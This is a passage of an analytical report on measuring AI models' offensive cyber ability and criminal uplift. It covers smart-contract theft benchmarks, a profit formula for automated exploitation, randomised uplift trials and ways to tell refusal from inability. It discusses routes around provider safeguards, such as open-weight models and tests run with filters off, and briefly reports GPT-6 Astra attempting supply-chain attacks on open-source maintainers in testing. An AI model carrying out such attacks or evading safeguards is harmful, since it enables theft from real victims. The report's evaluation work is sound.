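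An expert's time measures how difficult a task is for experts, and few criminals are experts. A task that takes a professional three hours might take an experienced ransomware intruder about as long, but a novice might need weeks or never finish. A model with a three-hour horizon would complete half of such tasks. It would give the intruder a cheap but unreliable substitute for his own work, and the novice an ability he lacks. The tests measured neither gain, because the model worked alone and nobody checked whether a novice could direct it at a real target.

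The expert times may also be too short. In the alerts that Kim and colleagues analysed, few professionals managed to take data out of a simulated network within 16 hours. The network was not The Last Ones, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that 20 hours could be optimistic for many professionals. People who already know a solution also tend to underestimate how long it takes to find. If the estimates are too short, AI systems compare better with people than their horizons suggest.

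The success rate a criminal needs depends on the crime. A thief who attacks a thousand similar companies can accept failure at half of them, so the 50% horizon may be a good guide. Someone who wants one particular company's files needs much higher reliability, because a failed attempt may alert the defenders. Retrying may not help either, since a model that fails because it overlooks something may overlook it every time.

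Criminals must also be able to use the model. If account controls block them from the strongest models, they can use open-weight models, which anyone can download. The best open-weight model in the Lyptus study, GLM-5, was 5.7 months behind the leading commercial models. According to Help Net Security, Haigh cites a lag of four to six months and expects open-weight models with abilities similar to Astra's during 2027. If the lag stays the same and criminals can afford the hardware, a commercial model's horizon may indicate what they could do without a provider's permission about half a year later.

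A longer horizon does not necessarily mean more money for a criminal. An intruder can earn a great deal from a five-minute break-in at a company that never changed a default password, and nothing from solving a 12-hour puzzle. Suppose, as an invented example, that an expert could break into 90% of the companies worth robbing within three hours. Raising a model's horizon from three hours to ten would then make a large difference only at the remaining 10%, although greater reliability on the easier targets would still help. To estimate the effect on theft, researchers would need to know how much money criminals could steal by completing tasks of each length.

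## Tests that measure theft by the money taken

One way to measure how much an AI system could steal is to let it steal from a copy of something that holds money, then count what it takes. Measuring in money also makes it possible to compare very different crimes. A click rate can't be compared directly with a time horizon, but a dollar from a fake investment scheme is worth as much to a criminal as a dollar from a break-in.

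For most software, researchers can only guess how much money an intruder could make from a flaw. They avoid this problem by testing AI on smart contracts, which are programs that hold and move cryptocurrency on a blockchain (a shared public record of transactions). A smart contract runs automatically, so someone who finds a mistake in its code may be able to withdraw other people's money without deceiving anyone. In November 2025, an attacker took more than $120 million from the trading service Balancer in this way, according to Xiao, Killian and colleagues.

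A blockchain's code and transactions are public, so researchers can copy it as it stood at a chosen moment and run the copy on an isolated computer. The copied contracts work like the originals, but the coins in them are worthless, so an agent can empty a contract without harming anyone. Researchers can then measure exactly how much it took.

### Contracts that real thieves had robbed

In late 2025, Xiao and colleagues published SCONE-bench, a test they built in a project run by Anthropic and the research training programme MATS. It consists of 405 smart contracts that thieves exploited between 2020 and 2025. An agent receives a contract's code and balances and has 60 minutes to write a working attack. It succeeds if it gains at least 0.1 units of the blockchain's main currency. The researchers convert the gain into dollars at the exchange rate on the day of the real theft.

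Together, ten models exploited 207 of the 405 contracts (51%) and took a simulated $550.1 million. A contract counted as exploited if any model succeeded in any of eight attempts, so a single run of a typical model would do worse.

Thieves had robbed 34 of the contracts after most of the models' training data ended. Three models together exploited 19 of these (56%), for at most $4.6 million. The best of them, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, has more recent training data, so the researchers tested it only on the 20 contracts robbed after 1 June 2025. It exploited 13 and took $3.7 million.

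*Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, May 2026) tested only Anthropic's models, using a new list of 12 thefts from 2026. Claude Mythos Preview exploited all 12 contracts and took $35 million, while the next-best model took about $20 million. The $35 million is not comparable with the earlier $4.6 million because the contracts were different.

### A baseline of successful thefts

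The human baseline in SCONE-bench is unusual because it consists of real crimes. But the benchmark includes only contracts that someone has already robbed, so humans automatically score 100%.

So the models' 51% does not show that thieves are better. Suppose thieves robbed 100 contracts in a year, and an AI system could have robbed 200, including only 50 of the contracts the thieves robbed. On a list of past thefts, the AI would score 50% and the thieves 100%, even though the AI could have robbed twice as many contracts.

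Other features of the design favour the AI. The researchers told it which contract to attack, whereas the thief had to pick one out of millions. They also removed thefts that depended on deceiving people or stealing passwords and keys, because their agent could not attempt these. The test therefore covered only thefts that exploited flaws in code. This evidence is too narrow to support Xiao and colleagues' conclusion that current agents could have carried out more than half of the blockchain exploits of 2025.

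They also describe the $4.6 million as a lower bound on the economic harm that AI could cause. But people had already stolen from these contracts, so an AI that stole the money first would mostly have replaced another thief. AI would add to the harm by robbing contracts that nobody else would have robbed, or by taking more of the money than other thieves would have.

Records of past thefts would be more informative if researchers divided the amount a model took from each contract by the amount the thief took. The human score would then no longer be the maximum by design, because a model could take money that the thief had overlooked.

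### Totals that depend on a few rich targets

Two contracts account for 92% of the $4.6 million. The other 17 that the models exploited were worth about $370,000 in total, an average of $22,000 each. Opus 4.5 took $3.5 million of its $3.7 million from one case, FPC.

GPT-5 also solved FPC but took only $1.12 million. Opus 4.5 took more because it attacked more of the places where the same flaw occurred. A success rate would treat the two models as equal here, which Xiao and colleagues reasonably give as a reason to count money. But if Opus 4.5 had taken only as much as GPT-5 from this one case, its total would have been nearly two thirds lower.

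A large total is also weak evidence of skill. Xiao and colleagues found that the money lost depended mainly on how much the contract held and had no meaningful link to the contract's complexity.

Progress looks much faster when measured by money taken than by the share of contracts exploited. In about a year, the models' revenue from recent thefts rose from $5,000 to $4.6 million, or 920-fold, while the share of contracts they exploited rose from 2% to 56%, or 28-fold. Xiao and colleagues calculated that revenue doubled every 1.3 months. Cheng and colleagues put the doubling time at 0.7 months for Anthropic's models since Opus 4.5. At that rate, $35 million would become about $5 trillion in a year, far more than the value that smart contracts secure, which OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026) puts at over $100 billion.

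### What the models may have read beforehand

After a large theft, security researchers often publish an explanation of the flaw. A model trained on that explanation may recall the attack instead of working it out. This is an example of training-data contamination, where the training data includes the test or its answers.

Contamination is unlikely to explain most of the SCONE-bench results, because the models did no worse on the 34 recent thefts (56%) than on the full list (51%), although the recent thefts may have been easier. A later correction also suggests that contamination had little effect. The Block's *AI agents pose immediate threat to smart contract security, Anthropic says* (2025) gives the original result as 17 of the 34 contracts (50%), and Gizmodo attributes it to Opus 4.5. Anthropic's page now leaves out the 14 thefts that might have been in this model's training data, and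 the model's success rate on the remaining 20 is 65%.

EVMbench, which OpenAI released in February 2026 with the cryptocurrency investment firm Paradigm, is more exposed to contamination. It uses 117 flaws that human auditors reported in 40 smart-contract reviews, most of them public competitions. Agents try to find the flaws, repair them or use them to steal funds. OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex scored 71.0% at stealing, against 33.3% for GPT-5, which is about six months older.

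Peng, Wu and Zhou (2026) point out in *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* that about 36 of the 40 collections of code were public before August 2025, so the newer models may have seen the answers. The security firm OpenZeppelin (2026) reviewed part of the list and judged that at least four of the flaws listed as serious could not be exploited. OpenZeppelin sells human audits, so it has a commercial interest in the question, but it published its technical reasons for all four.

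EVMbench scores an agent by the share of each target's funds that it takes, so one contract holding a lot of money cannot dominate the score, as it can in SCONE-bench. But the theft test covers only 24 vulnerabilities, so a few lucky or unlucky runs can change the result a lot. When Peng and colleagues repeated the test, GPT-5.3-Codex scored between 41% and 50%, depending on how much reasoning they allowed, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 came first with 61.1%.

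Peng and colleagues then tested five agents on 22 real thefts that took place after all the models had been released. The agents had six hours for each theft, and all 110 attempts failed. The flaws behind these thefts were not impossible to find, since the best agent identified 65% of them in a separate test.

These failures seem to contradict SCONE-bench, where Opus 4.5 exploited 13 of 20 recent contracts. The help the agents received is a more likely cause of the difference than the models, because Peng and colleagues used the newer Opus 4.6. In SCONE-bench, the agents had eight attempts, a summary of the contract's balances, a tool for finding the best way to trade stolen coins and a starting balance of a million coins. Peng and colleagues' agents had to gather the information and prepare the funds themselves, and they often failed to combine borrowing, permissions and trades in one attack.

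A real thief has to do this work too, so the stricter test is more realistic in that respect. But a thief can write the necessary tools once and use them on every target. Nearly every agent recognised the flaw in six of the 22 cases, so the total failure is surprising and may be partly due to the set-up. The success rate of a reasonably well-prepared criminal using these models was probably between the two results.

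### Rewards for reporting flaws

Ordinary software holds no money to steal, so *BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) values each flaw at the bounty paid for reporting it. The paper covers 40 flaws in 25 real software systems, with bounties from $10 to $30,485.

OpenAI's Codex with the o3 model found 12.5% of the flaws without being told where to look, the highest share of any agent tested. Those flaws were worth $3,720, and running the agent cost $123. When given a description of each flaw, an agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet exploited 67.5% of them, also the highest share. Both models date from early 2025, so the scores are weak evidence of what AI can do now.

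Zhang and colleagues give no dollar total for exploiting flaws, because the harm from an attack is harder to price. A criminal's gain from a flaw could be much higher or lower than the bounty. One flaw let a user of an online service delete another customer's project. The company had good reason to pay for the report, but a thief would earn nothing from doing so. BountyBench therefore measures what an AI system could earn as an honest researcher, although some models of criminal risk also use its scores.

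| Test | Targets | What the money represents | Human baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCONE-bench | Contracts that thieves robbed | Coins taken from a copy, in dollars | Successful thefts |
| EVMbench | Contracts that auditors reviewed | Share of the target's funds taken | Flaws that auditors reported |
| BountyBench | Software with published flaws | Reward paid for a report | Reports that earned a reward |

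People have a perfect score by construction in all three tests, because each list contains only flaws that somebody found.

### From money taken to profit

Xiao and colleagues also had GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 search for flaws in 2,849 recently created contracts. None had known flaws, so people did not start with a perfect score. Each model had one attempt per contract and found two new flaws, and exploiting them would have brought in $3,694. Running GPT-5 on all the contracts cost $3,476, which would have left a profit of $218.

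Four days after the agent found one of the flaws, a real attacker used it to take about $1,000. An anonymous hacker rescued the money exposed by the other flaw and returned it to its owners.

The expected profit from searching one contract is:

net profit = p × V × (1 − L) − C

Here p is the chance that the search leads to a successful theft, V is the value of such a theft, L is the share lost in selling and laundering the proceeds, and C is the cost of the search. In this search, p was 2 in 2,849, or 0.07%, V averaged $1,847 and C was $1.22. If L is zero, the expected revenue is $1.30 per contract and the expected profit is 8 cents.

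Losing 6% of the stolen money to laundering would wipe out this profit. At a hypothetical 20%, the thief would lose 18 cents per contract, or about $520 over the whole search. The simulation includes part of the cost of selling, because the agent had to exchange what it stole for the blockchain's main currency. It leaves out turning that currency into spendable money without getting caught, which is where other frauds may often fail.

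Competition could matter even more. If someone else reached the money first half the time, p would halve and the thief would lose 57 cents per contract before any laundering.

Two flaws are also too few to estimate p reliably. A second search of similar contracts could easily find four flaws or none, and if it found none, the thief would lose the full $3,476. Xiao and colleagues say their result proves that profitable theft by an autonomous agent is technically feasible. The result shows that an agent can find and exploit new flaws, but the profit is too small and uncertain to show that a criminal could make a living this way.

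Falling costs would make such a search more profitable. Across four generations of Claude models, the number of tokens needed for a successful attack fell by about two thirds in under six months. If C also fell by two thirds, the search would make about $1,800 even after losing 20% to laundering. A thief could also reduce the cost by skipping contracts that are unlikely to have a flaw.

A thief who could afford many failures might not need most searches to make a profit. One theft as large as the $3.5 million FPC theft would pay for about 1,000 searches of this size. Multiplying $3.5 million by the 0.07% chance of success gives about $2,450 per contract, but this is not a sound estimate of expected revenue, because most of the contracts in the search held far less money, and OpenAI notes that widely used contracts get much more scrutiny and may be harder to exploit.

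## Trials of whether AI help makes attackers more successful

The tests on copied contracts and simulated networks measure what a model can do on its own. Many criminals would use AI as one tool among several, and its value to them would depend on what they could already do. Researchers measure that value in uplift trials.

### How an uplift trial works

In a randomised uplift trial, researchers sort volunteers into tiers by skill, then randomly assign some people in each tier to use AI and the rest to a control group. Everyone attempts the same tasks under the same time limit, and the uplift for a tier is the difference in performance between its two groups. Random assignment matters because people who choose to use AI may be keener, richer or more skilled than people who don't. With random assignment, such differences between the groups arise only by chance, and statisticians can calculate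 how large they are likely to be.

Researchers can measure completed attacks, completed steps or time taken. Completed attacks are the closest measure to actual crime, but if hardly any participants complete one, there are too few to compare. Counting steps gives some information about every participant, though a thief who completes nine steps out of ten may earn nothing.

A trial's result also depends on what the control group is allowed to use. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, interviewed 16 people who had run uplift studies of language models. Some studies had limited the control group to basic internet search or other tools without AI, while others had let it consult human experts. AI will usually look more useful when the control group has no experts to consult. In a trial meant to forecast crime, the control group should probably have whatever an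 offender could get without AI, including published attack tools.

To stop the control group from secretly using AI, some researchers lend out restricted laptops. Others offer an amnesty after the study, so that people who cheated can admit it and the researchers can exclude their results. But excluding them can bias the study. If the people who struggled most were also the most likely to cheat, the remaining control group will be more skilled on average than the original group, and the study will underestimate how much AI helps.

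The AI can change during a study. An interviewee working on a cybersecurity trial noticed that a model refused more requests after an update, and the team could no longer get the older version. Another interviewee expected AI to help people who had never used a chatbot only a little, but thought they might do much better after six months of practice. A trial of beginners may therefore underestimate what criminals will achieve once they are used to the tool.

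Meta ran an early, non-randomized uplift study in 2024. *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024) describes the participants as 62 Meta employees, 31 of them experts in offensive security. The other 31 counted as novices, but they had technical backgrounds and had to know the Linux command line, so they were well above typical beginners. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), each person attempted one hacking challenge with only the internet, then another of similar difficulty with the internet and Meta's model Llama 3 405B. Meta recorded how far each person got in finding and exploiting a weakness, and how long it took. Neither experts nor novices improved significantly with the model.

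Everyone in Meta's study did the first challenge without AI and the second with it, so the AI's effect can't be separated from the effects of practice, tiredness and any difference between the challenges. Tiredness could have hidden a real benefit, or practice could have made a useless model look helpful.

### RAND's trial with 157 people

RAND's trial for UK AISI avoided this problem by giving AI to half the participants and comparing them with the other half. It ran from September 2025 to January 2026 and tested people less skilled than expert attackers. The 157 participants had eight hours to attempt three attack chains, which covered network operations, breaking into operating systems, and finding and exploiting software flaws. RAND offered the AI group chatbot access to OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

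On the easiest chain, Aguirre and colleagues found that AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 among more technical participants. Almost nobody completed the harder chains, with or without AI. The estimated effects of AI on completing whole chains were generally not statistically significant, so differences of that size could easily have arisen by chance.

AI helped novices most with the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift and attribute it to some combination of basic knowledge and the motivation to carry on. If the AI mainly kept bored volunteers going, it would help real offenders less than it helped the participants, because a criminal who expects to make money already has a motive to carry on. The benefit would carry over better if the AI mainly taught participants how to start.

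Among participants who completed a challenge, novices were 2.2 times faster with AI and technical participants 1.4 times faster. These differences were not significant either, and leaving out people who didn't finish makes them hard to interpret. Suppose, with invented figures, that ten strong participants in the control group finish in four hours each. With AI, ten equally strong participants finish in two hours each, and seven weaker ones, who would have failed without it, finish in six. The average with AI is about 3.6 hours, so AI appears to save only 9% of the time, although it halved the time of every strong participant. The true saving for novices could therefore be larger than RAND's figure, but with so few finishers it could also be much smaller.

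The trial measured the value of models with their safeguards on, and half of the AI group had at least one request refused. The same people might have gained more from a model that never refused.

### How large an effect the trial could detect

A trial's statistical power is the chance that it will produce a significant result when a real effect of a given size exists. Researchers usually aim for 80%. For a comparison of two success rates, the smallest difference that a trial can detect with 80% power is approximately:

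difference = 2.8 × √((p₁ × (1 − p₁) + p₂ × (1 − p₂)) ÷ n)

p₁ is the completion rate in the control group, p₂ is the rate with AI, and n is the number of people in each group. The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, for the usual 5% significance threshold, and 0.84, for the 80% power.

If the 157 participants were split evenly between two tiers, each tier had about 39 people with AI and 39 without. The answer also depends on how many people could complete the chain unaided, so the table gives three possibilities.

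| Completion rate without AI | Detectable uplift in one tier (39 per group) | Detectable uplift in both tiers together (78 per group) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 25 points | 17 points |
| 30% | 30 points | 22 points |
| 50% | 29 points | 21 points |

The trial was too small to reliably detect an 18-percentage-point uplift among novices. If 30% of novices could complete the chain without AI and the true uplift was 18 points, a trial of this size would produce a statistically significant result only about 38% of the time. To raise that to 80%, RAND would have needed about 111 novices in each group. To have the same chance of detecting a 5-point uplift among technical participants, it would have needed about 1,400 in each group.

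With the same 30% assumption, the 95% interval for the novices' uplift runs from about −3 to 39 points. The result is therefore consistent both with AI having no effect on novices and with AI more than doubling their success rate. The claim that novices gained more than technical participants is weaker still, because it compares two uncertain differences. The gap between the two groups' uplifts is 13 points, with an interval of about ±30 points, and confirming a gap of that size would take roughly 1,700 people.

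These figures are approximate. If the tiers were unequal in size, the trial would have less statistical power for the smaller one. Having each person attempt only some of the chains would also reduce power. Adjusting for participants' earlier experience could increase it somewhat, but no plausible adjustment would make up for a shortage of more than a thousand people.

The harder chains support a firmer conclusion, even though almost no one succeeded at them. If none of 78 people with AI completed a chain, their true completion rate would probably be below 4%. So the chatbots of 2025 did not enable people like these to complete a difficult attack, at least within eight hours.

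RAND's trial was not unusually small. The 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed had a median of 110 participants, and only three had more than 1,000.

### Counting steps instead of completed attacks

Giving credit for partial progress can yield more information from a small trial. Che, Poveda and colleagues did this in *Script Kiddie Uplift* for "script kiddies", unskilled attackers who traditionally rely on programs written by others. They designed eight tasks that such a person might realistically attempt and divided each into steps that experts had checked.

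The researchers first tested ten models and found that most could write complete, working code for the steps. They then had 38 novices make 101 attempts at the tasks. In some attempts the novices had code written by a language model, and in the others they had only the internet. Novices with the code got 0.88 of a step further on average (95% interval 0.16 to 1.71) and completed more steps in seven of the eight tasks.

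A second analysis was less conclusive. For each task, Che and colleagues estimated the chance that a randomly chosen attempt with the code would beat a randomly chosen attempt without it, where 0.5 means no difference. The average was 0.59, with an interval from 0.46 to 0.72, so the code may have made no difference. Che and colleagues attribute the uncertainty to the small number of tasks, which is reasonable, since there were only about 13 attempts per task across both conditions. Together, the two analyses are moderate evidence that the code helped.

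An extra step matters to a criminal only if it brings a successful attack closer, and an extra 0.88 of a step could decide whether one task succeeds but make no difference to another. The help also differed from RAND's, because someone who starts with working code doesn't have to know what to ask a chatbot. The study therefore doesn't test a difficulty that may have held RAND's novices back.

Some participants did tasks both with and without the code. Among them, people below the 60th percentile closed an average of 47% of the gap to the top performers. This looks like stronger evidence than RAND's that AI helps the weakest most, but part of the gain may be regression to the mean. If the researchers ranked people by their unaided scores, the lower group would include some who had merely had a bad day or an unsuitable task, and who would tend to score better next time anyway. A test of skill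 before the experiment would have avoided this problem.

### What the NeuroGrid contest compared

Hack The Box's NeuroGrid contest of November 2025 was far larger, and people often describe its results as the opposite of RAND's. The company compared 120 teams that used AI with 958 human-only teams on 36 hacking challenges over 72 hours. Mitchell (2026), in *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies*, concluded that AI had made experienced teams more productive and slowed weaker ones down.

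According to Hack The Box's *AI-Augmented vs Human-Only Cybersecurity Performance Benchmark Report*, the top 5% of AI-augmented teams solved challenges about 4.1 times as fast as the top 5% of human-only teams. But the AI-augmented teams' advantage in the share of challenges solved was smallest among the top teams.

| Teams compared | Ratio of solve rates, AI to human-only | Ratio of speeds |
|---|---|---|
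| All | 3.2 | 1.4 |
| Top 25% | 2.84 | – |
| Top 10% | 2.3 | 2.9 |
| Top 5% | 1.69 | 4.1 |

The overall speed figure is doubtful because Help Net Security reports that AI teams were slightly slower on average, while the company reports that they were 43% faster. Mitchell adds that lower-ranked AI teams took 12.5% longer than comparable human-only teams, often because they got stuck in unproductive loops.

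The ratio of 3.2 can also be misleading. Only 46% of human-only teams solved anything, compared with about 73% of AI teams. Among teams that solved at least one challenge, the average solve rate was 16% for human-only teams and 27% for AI teams, a ratio of 1.7. Many of the teams with no solutions may have looked at one challenge and left. If so, much of the 3.2 ratio reflects how seriously people took the contest. Hack The Box also calculated a separate ratio for each challenge and averaged them, which gives great weight to challenges that few human teams solved. If 4% of AI teams and 0.5% of human-only teams solve a challenge, it contributes a ratio of 8, although the solve rates differ by only 3.5 percentage points.

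### How self-selection could favour the top teams

NeuroGrid's teams chose whether to enter with AI, and those that did had to connect an agent to the contest's systems. That would tend to attract people who already had a working agent and could afford to run it. In *Neurogrid CTF*, a contestant called 0ca (2025) describes entering BoxPwnr, an agent that already supported Hack The Box contests. BoxPwnr came fifth in what 0ca calls an AI-only competition, held alongside a human-only version.

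0ca began with a free model, which solved 8 challenges, then moved to stronger models and other coding agents, which solved more than 20 others. 0ca says a lack of money and time limited the result. 0ca started the agents, noticed when they stopped and prompted them to try something else, but worked more closely with a model on five challenges. Because this entry was an agent with a human supervisor, comparing it with a human team doesn't measure how much AI help improves people's results.

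Another problem is that Hack The Box defined "elite" by a team's rank in this contest, which already reflected the AI's help. Suppose the AI teams' results depended only on how much they spent on agents, not on hacking skill. The highest-ranked AI teams would then be the biggest spenders, running many fast agents at once, and the lowest-ranked would have weak agents caught in loops. Hack The Box would still find that "elite" teams gained the most speed and the weakest gained none, even though skilled hackers had benefited no more from AI than unskilled ones.

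The top group was also small. If the company took the top 5% of each side, it compared about 6 AI teams with about 48 human-only teams, so a few well-designed agents could account for the speed result.

The falling solve-rate advantage can also be explained by strong teams having less room to improve than weak ones. The best human-only team solved all 36 challenges, so AI could not have helped it solve more. The narrowing ratio is therefore weak evidence that AI helps beginners more than experts, and the speed figures are also weak evidence that it helps experts more.

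### Whether AI levels skill

AI levels skill if it narrows the gap in success between weak and strong attackers. The RAND and *Script Kiddie Uplift* results suggest that it does, but do not establish it. Hack The Box (2026) also claims in a press release about NeuroGrid that AI "levels the playing field", but adds that the effect depends on the team's skills. Cisco Talos, the technology company's threat research group, studied traces left by real attackers and concluded that what they achieved with AI depended heavily on their existing skill. Novices could create harmful software, but with limited success, while advanced users built much more sophisticated tools.

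These findings can all be true because the difficulty of a task affects who gains from AI. Suppose that AI triples everyone's odds of success on every task, where odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. The invented figures below show the effect on a novice and an expert.

| Task | Novice without AI | Novice with AI | Expert without AI | Expert with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
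| Easy | 20% | 43% | 80% | 92% |
| Hard | 1% | 3% | 20% | 43% |

The AI gives the novice and the expert the same help on both tasks. On the easy task, the novice gains 23 points and the expert 12, so AI appears to narrow the skill gap. On the hard task, the novice gains 2 points and the expert 23, so AI appears to widen it.

RAND's results fit this pattern. Novices seemed to gain more on the easiest chain, and almost everyone failed the harder ones. The trial did not include expert attackers, who might have gained a great deal on the harder chains. Cisco Talos looked at what people had built, which made it easier for experts to show an advantage. Its evidence also over-represents careless offenders, as criminal records usually do.

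Researchers would need to measure skill beforehand, assign AI at random within each skill tier and include tasks from easy to very hard to settle the dispute. None of these studies did all of that with enough people. The number of attackers who can carry out a successful attack may matter more to victims, though, and AI can raise that number whether or not it closes the gap between skill tiers.

### The same challenges with AI agents

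In 2026, Sperisen and colleagues tested two models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, on RAND's challenges. The models ran in Claude Code, an Anthropic program that lets a model run commands on a computer. They solved each challenge in under an hour, including those that almost every participant had failed, and all the challenges together cost less than $20. The researchers included no meaningful knowledge of hacking in their instructions and intervened mainly to deal with frozen processes.

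The follow-up had no recruited participants and no control group, so it measured autonomous capability with a little supervision, whereas the original randomised trial measured uplift. At least three things had changed between them: the models were newer, an agent had replaced the chatbot, and a person no longer carried out the attack.

RAND first tested people using older models as chatbots, then tested newer models as agents. Both the model and the format changed, so the results don't show how much of the improvement came from each. Separating the two effects would require testing older models as agents and people using newer models as chatbots, though other studies give some indication of how much each contributed.

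Newer models probably account for part of it. UK AISI compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on its cyber ranges, and each generation did better than the one before with the same token budget. All seven worked as agents, so the improvement did not come from replacing chatbots with agents.

The change to an agent probably mattered as well. A chatbot user has to understand a suggestion, type the command, read the error and describe it to the model, while an agent runs the commands and reads the errors itself. RAND's participants had GPT-5 as a chatbot and mostly failed the harder chains. In the ARTEMIS study, GPT-5 inside a well-designed agent found real flaws on a university network and placed ahead of several professionals. The tasks were different and ARTEMIS was more elaborate than an ordinary agent, but the comparison suggests that some 2025 models could do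 more than RAND's participants got them to do.

An AI working alone is also not limited by a person's time and patience. UK AISI found that raising the token budget from 10 million to 100 million improved performance by up to 59%, and that the operator needed no particular technical skill to benefit. Someone copying messages to and from a chatbot could hardly use 100 million tokens in eight hours, and a discouraged volunteer would probably stop much sooner.

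Sperisen and colleagues saw a model use progress that a different model had made earlier on the same target, which made the run easier, faster and cheaper than starting from scratch. This makes the speed and cost of the follow-up less certain. The researchers reasonably treat such reuse as a danger in itself, because a company that only partly repairs the damage from a break-in may leave the next attacker a quicker way in.

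Sperisen and colleagues conclude that anyone who can install Claude Code could now solve these challenges. That seems likely, but RAND's own researchers ran the agents and presumably knew what a correct solution looked like. A novice might stop a slow agent too soon or accept a false claim of success. There is little direct evidence on this. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (Schachner and Wachter, 2026) followed one student who used the CAI agent on puzzles from an Austrian contest. The paper found that the agent made starting easier by giving her an overview and a structure. The student was one of the paper's two authors and had about six years of technical work experience. She was compared with 29 people who had attempted the same puzzles, but most of them had some experience of using AI in their work, so they were not a clean control group.

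### When the model does better without the person

*Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* (2026), an essay on Schneier on Security, describes modern AI as "a universal adviser" for people who want to do harm. RAND's first trial shows that advice is limited because the person still has to carry it out. An agent removes much of that limitation, but it also makes uplift harder to interpret.

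*Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) describes a study of 41 participants in a live contest who could use an AI assistant. The researchers also tested four autonomous agents on the same new challenges. The teams handed more of the work to the assistant as the contest went on. The agents, which wrote their own prompts and chose their own tools, still did better than most of the human teams and reached second place, which means that many teams would have done better to leave the whole challenge to an agent.

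Suppose that novices without AI succeed in 5% of attempts and an agent alone succeeds in 95%. If novices given the agent insist on directing it and succeed in 40%, the measured uplift will be 35 percentage points. If they start the agent and leave it alone, the uplift will be 90 points. The difference comes entirely from how much people interfere with the same agent. Criminals would soon learn to interfere less, so the lower figure would underestimate the danger.

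Skill tiers also lose much of their meaning when participants leave the work to an agent, because their previous skill no longer affects the result. Suppose a novice succeeds in 5% of attempts alone, a technical participant succeeds in 30%, and both succeed in 95% with the agent. The novice's uplift is 90 points and the technical participant's is 65, only because the novice started lower.

Uplift remains a useful measure for the parts of a crime where a person still makes a difference, such as choosing a profitable target, getting past a bank's checks or moving the money. Aguirre and colleagues recommend concentrating on bottlenecks, where a little help could quickly produce many more successful attacks. For technical tasks, researchers can now find these bottlenecks fairly cheaply by running an agent on every step first and recruiting people only for the steps where it fails.

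That order would also help with timing. RAND finished its trial in January 2026 and published it in May, by which time agents could solve all the challenges. Repeating the trial with newer models would require recruiting another 157 people, while repeating the follow-up would cost about $20 in model use.

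## Telling what a model can do from what it will do

Sperisen and colleagues' follow-up was easy to interpret because the agents succeeded. A failure is harder to interpret, because a model that doesn't complete a harmful task may have lacked the skill or refused to use it.

Amazon's safety report, *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues, 2025), shows how easily what a model can do can be confused with what it will do. Tested with its safeguards switched on, Nova Premier solved no more of the 40 capture-the-flag tasks than the previous model, although it did better on written questions about security. In one task, a content filter stopped the model before it produced a working attack. In a codebreaking task, it described a correct plan but never did the arithmetic.

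Krishna and colleagues think the second kind of failure probably came from safety training, but a model that could describe the method and not carry it out would have failed in the same way. Because of this ambiguity, and because the filter caused some of the failures, the solve rate can't support their conclusion that greater knowledge had not made the model better at real attacks. METR, which reviewed a different part of the report, on AI research, found no sign that refusals were hiding ability in six research tasks, but advised Amazon to repeat some other tests with safeguards disabled.

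### Two models with the same score

The chance that a harmful request leads to a successful attack is the product of two probabilities:

P(observed success) = P(attempt) × P(success given attempt)

Suppose model A attempts 90% of harmful tasks and succeeds in 10% of its attempts, while model B attempts 10% and succeeds in 90% of its attempts. Both complete 9% of the tasks. If someone removed the safeguards and both models attempted every task, A would complete 10% and B could complete up to 90%.

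Without safeguards, B might score less than 90%, because the tasks it did not refuse may have been unusually easy. If it could complete only 30% of the others, it would score 36% (0.1 × 90% + 0.9 × 30%). That is still four times its original score of 9%, which would have badly understated the risk.

The models also differ while their safeguards are in place. In 100 requests, A makes 81 failed attacks along with its 9 successful ones, while B makes one failed attack. A failed attack takes time and may alert the victim, whereas after a refusal the criminal only has to send another request. B would therefore be the better tool for someone who could keep asking, unless the provider noticed the refused requests and closed the account.

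### Ways to separate refusal from inability

The most direct way to measure what a model can do is to test it with its safeguards switched off. UK AISI does this with cyber classifiers, the filters that developers use to block help with cyberattacks. A classifier is separate from the model, so a model without one may still refuse because of its training. A developer can avoid this by testing a version trained not to refuse. Both methods estimate what a criminal could do if the safeguards failed, not what an ordinary customer would get.

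The difference between what a model can do and what it will do can be large, as GPT-6 Astra shows. Gooding reports in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting known software flaws that OpenAI ran without its production safeguards. The version that OpenAI released to customers refuses to write even a demonstration attack.

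Researchers can also leave the safeguards on and give the model a harmless task that needs the same skills. In Squire's furniture test, the harmless version could be an honest seller who asks for a deposit. If a model plays the honest seller but declines to play the fraudster, it probably has the skills and is refusing to use them. The comparison is less reliable the more the two tasks differ, and in this example only the fraudster has to explain why the furniture hasn't arrived.

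A third remedy is to score refusal and competence separately. *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (Young and Moody, 2026) describes several tests that do this. RedCode runs the model's code on an isolated computer, so researchers can tell a refusal from a program that doesn't work. MalwareBench records whether the model refused and grades any answer's quality on a four-point scale. JAWS-Bench checks in four stages whether the model complied, whether the answer served the harmful purpose, whether the code was valid and whether it ran. In the simplest part of JAWS-Bench, agents accepted 61% of the requests, and 27% led to code that ran from start to finish. If both figures are shares of all requests, the success rate among accepted requests was about 44%.

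Finally, researchers can test the product that customers use, as Squire and RAND did. The result may depend on the account, because OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse a wider range of requests from users it has flagged as potentially high-risk. A researcher with an ordinary account could therefore measure a lower refusal rate than a suspected criminal would face.

| Test | Question it answers | Main weakness |
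|---|---|---|
| Filters switched off | What can the model do if the filters fail? | The model may still refuse |
| Version trained not to refuse | What can the model do if it always tries? | Extra training may change its abilities |
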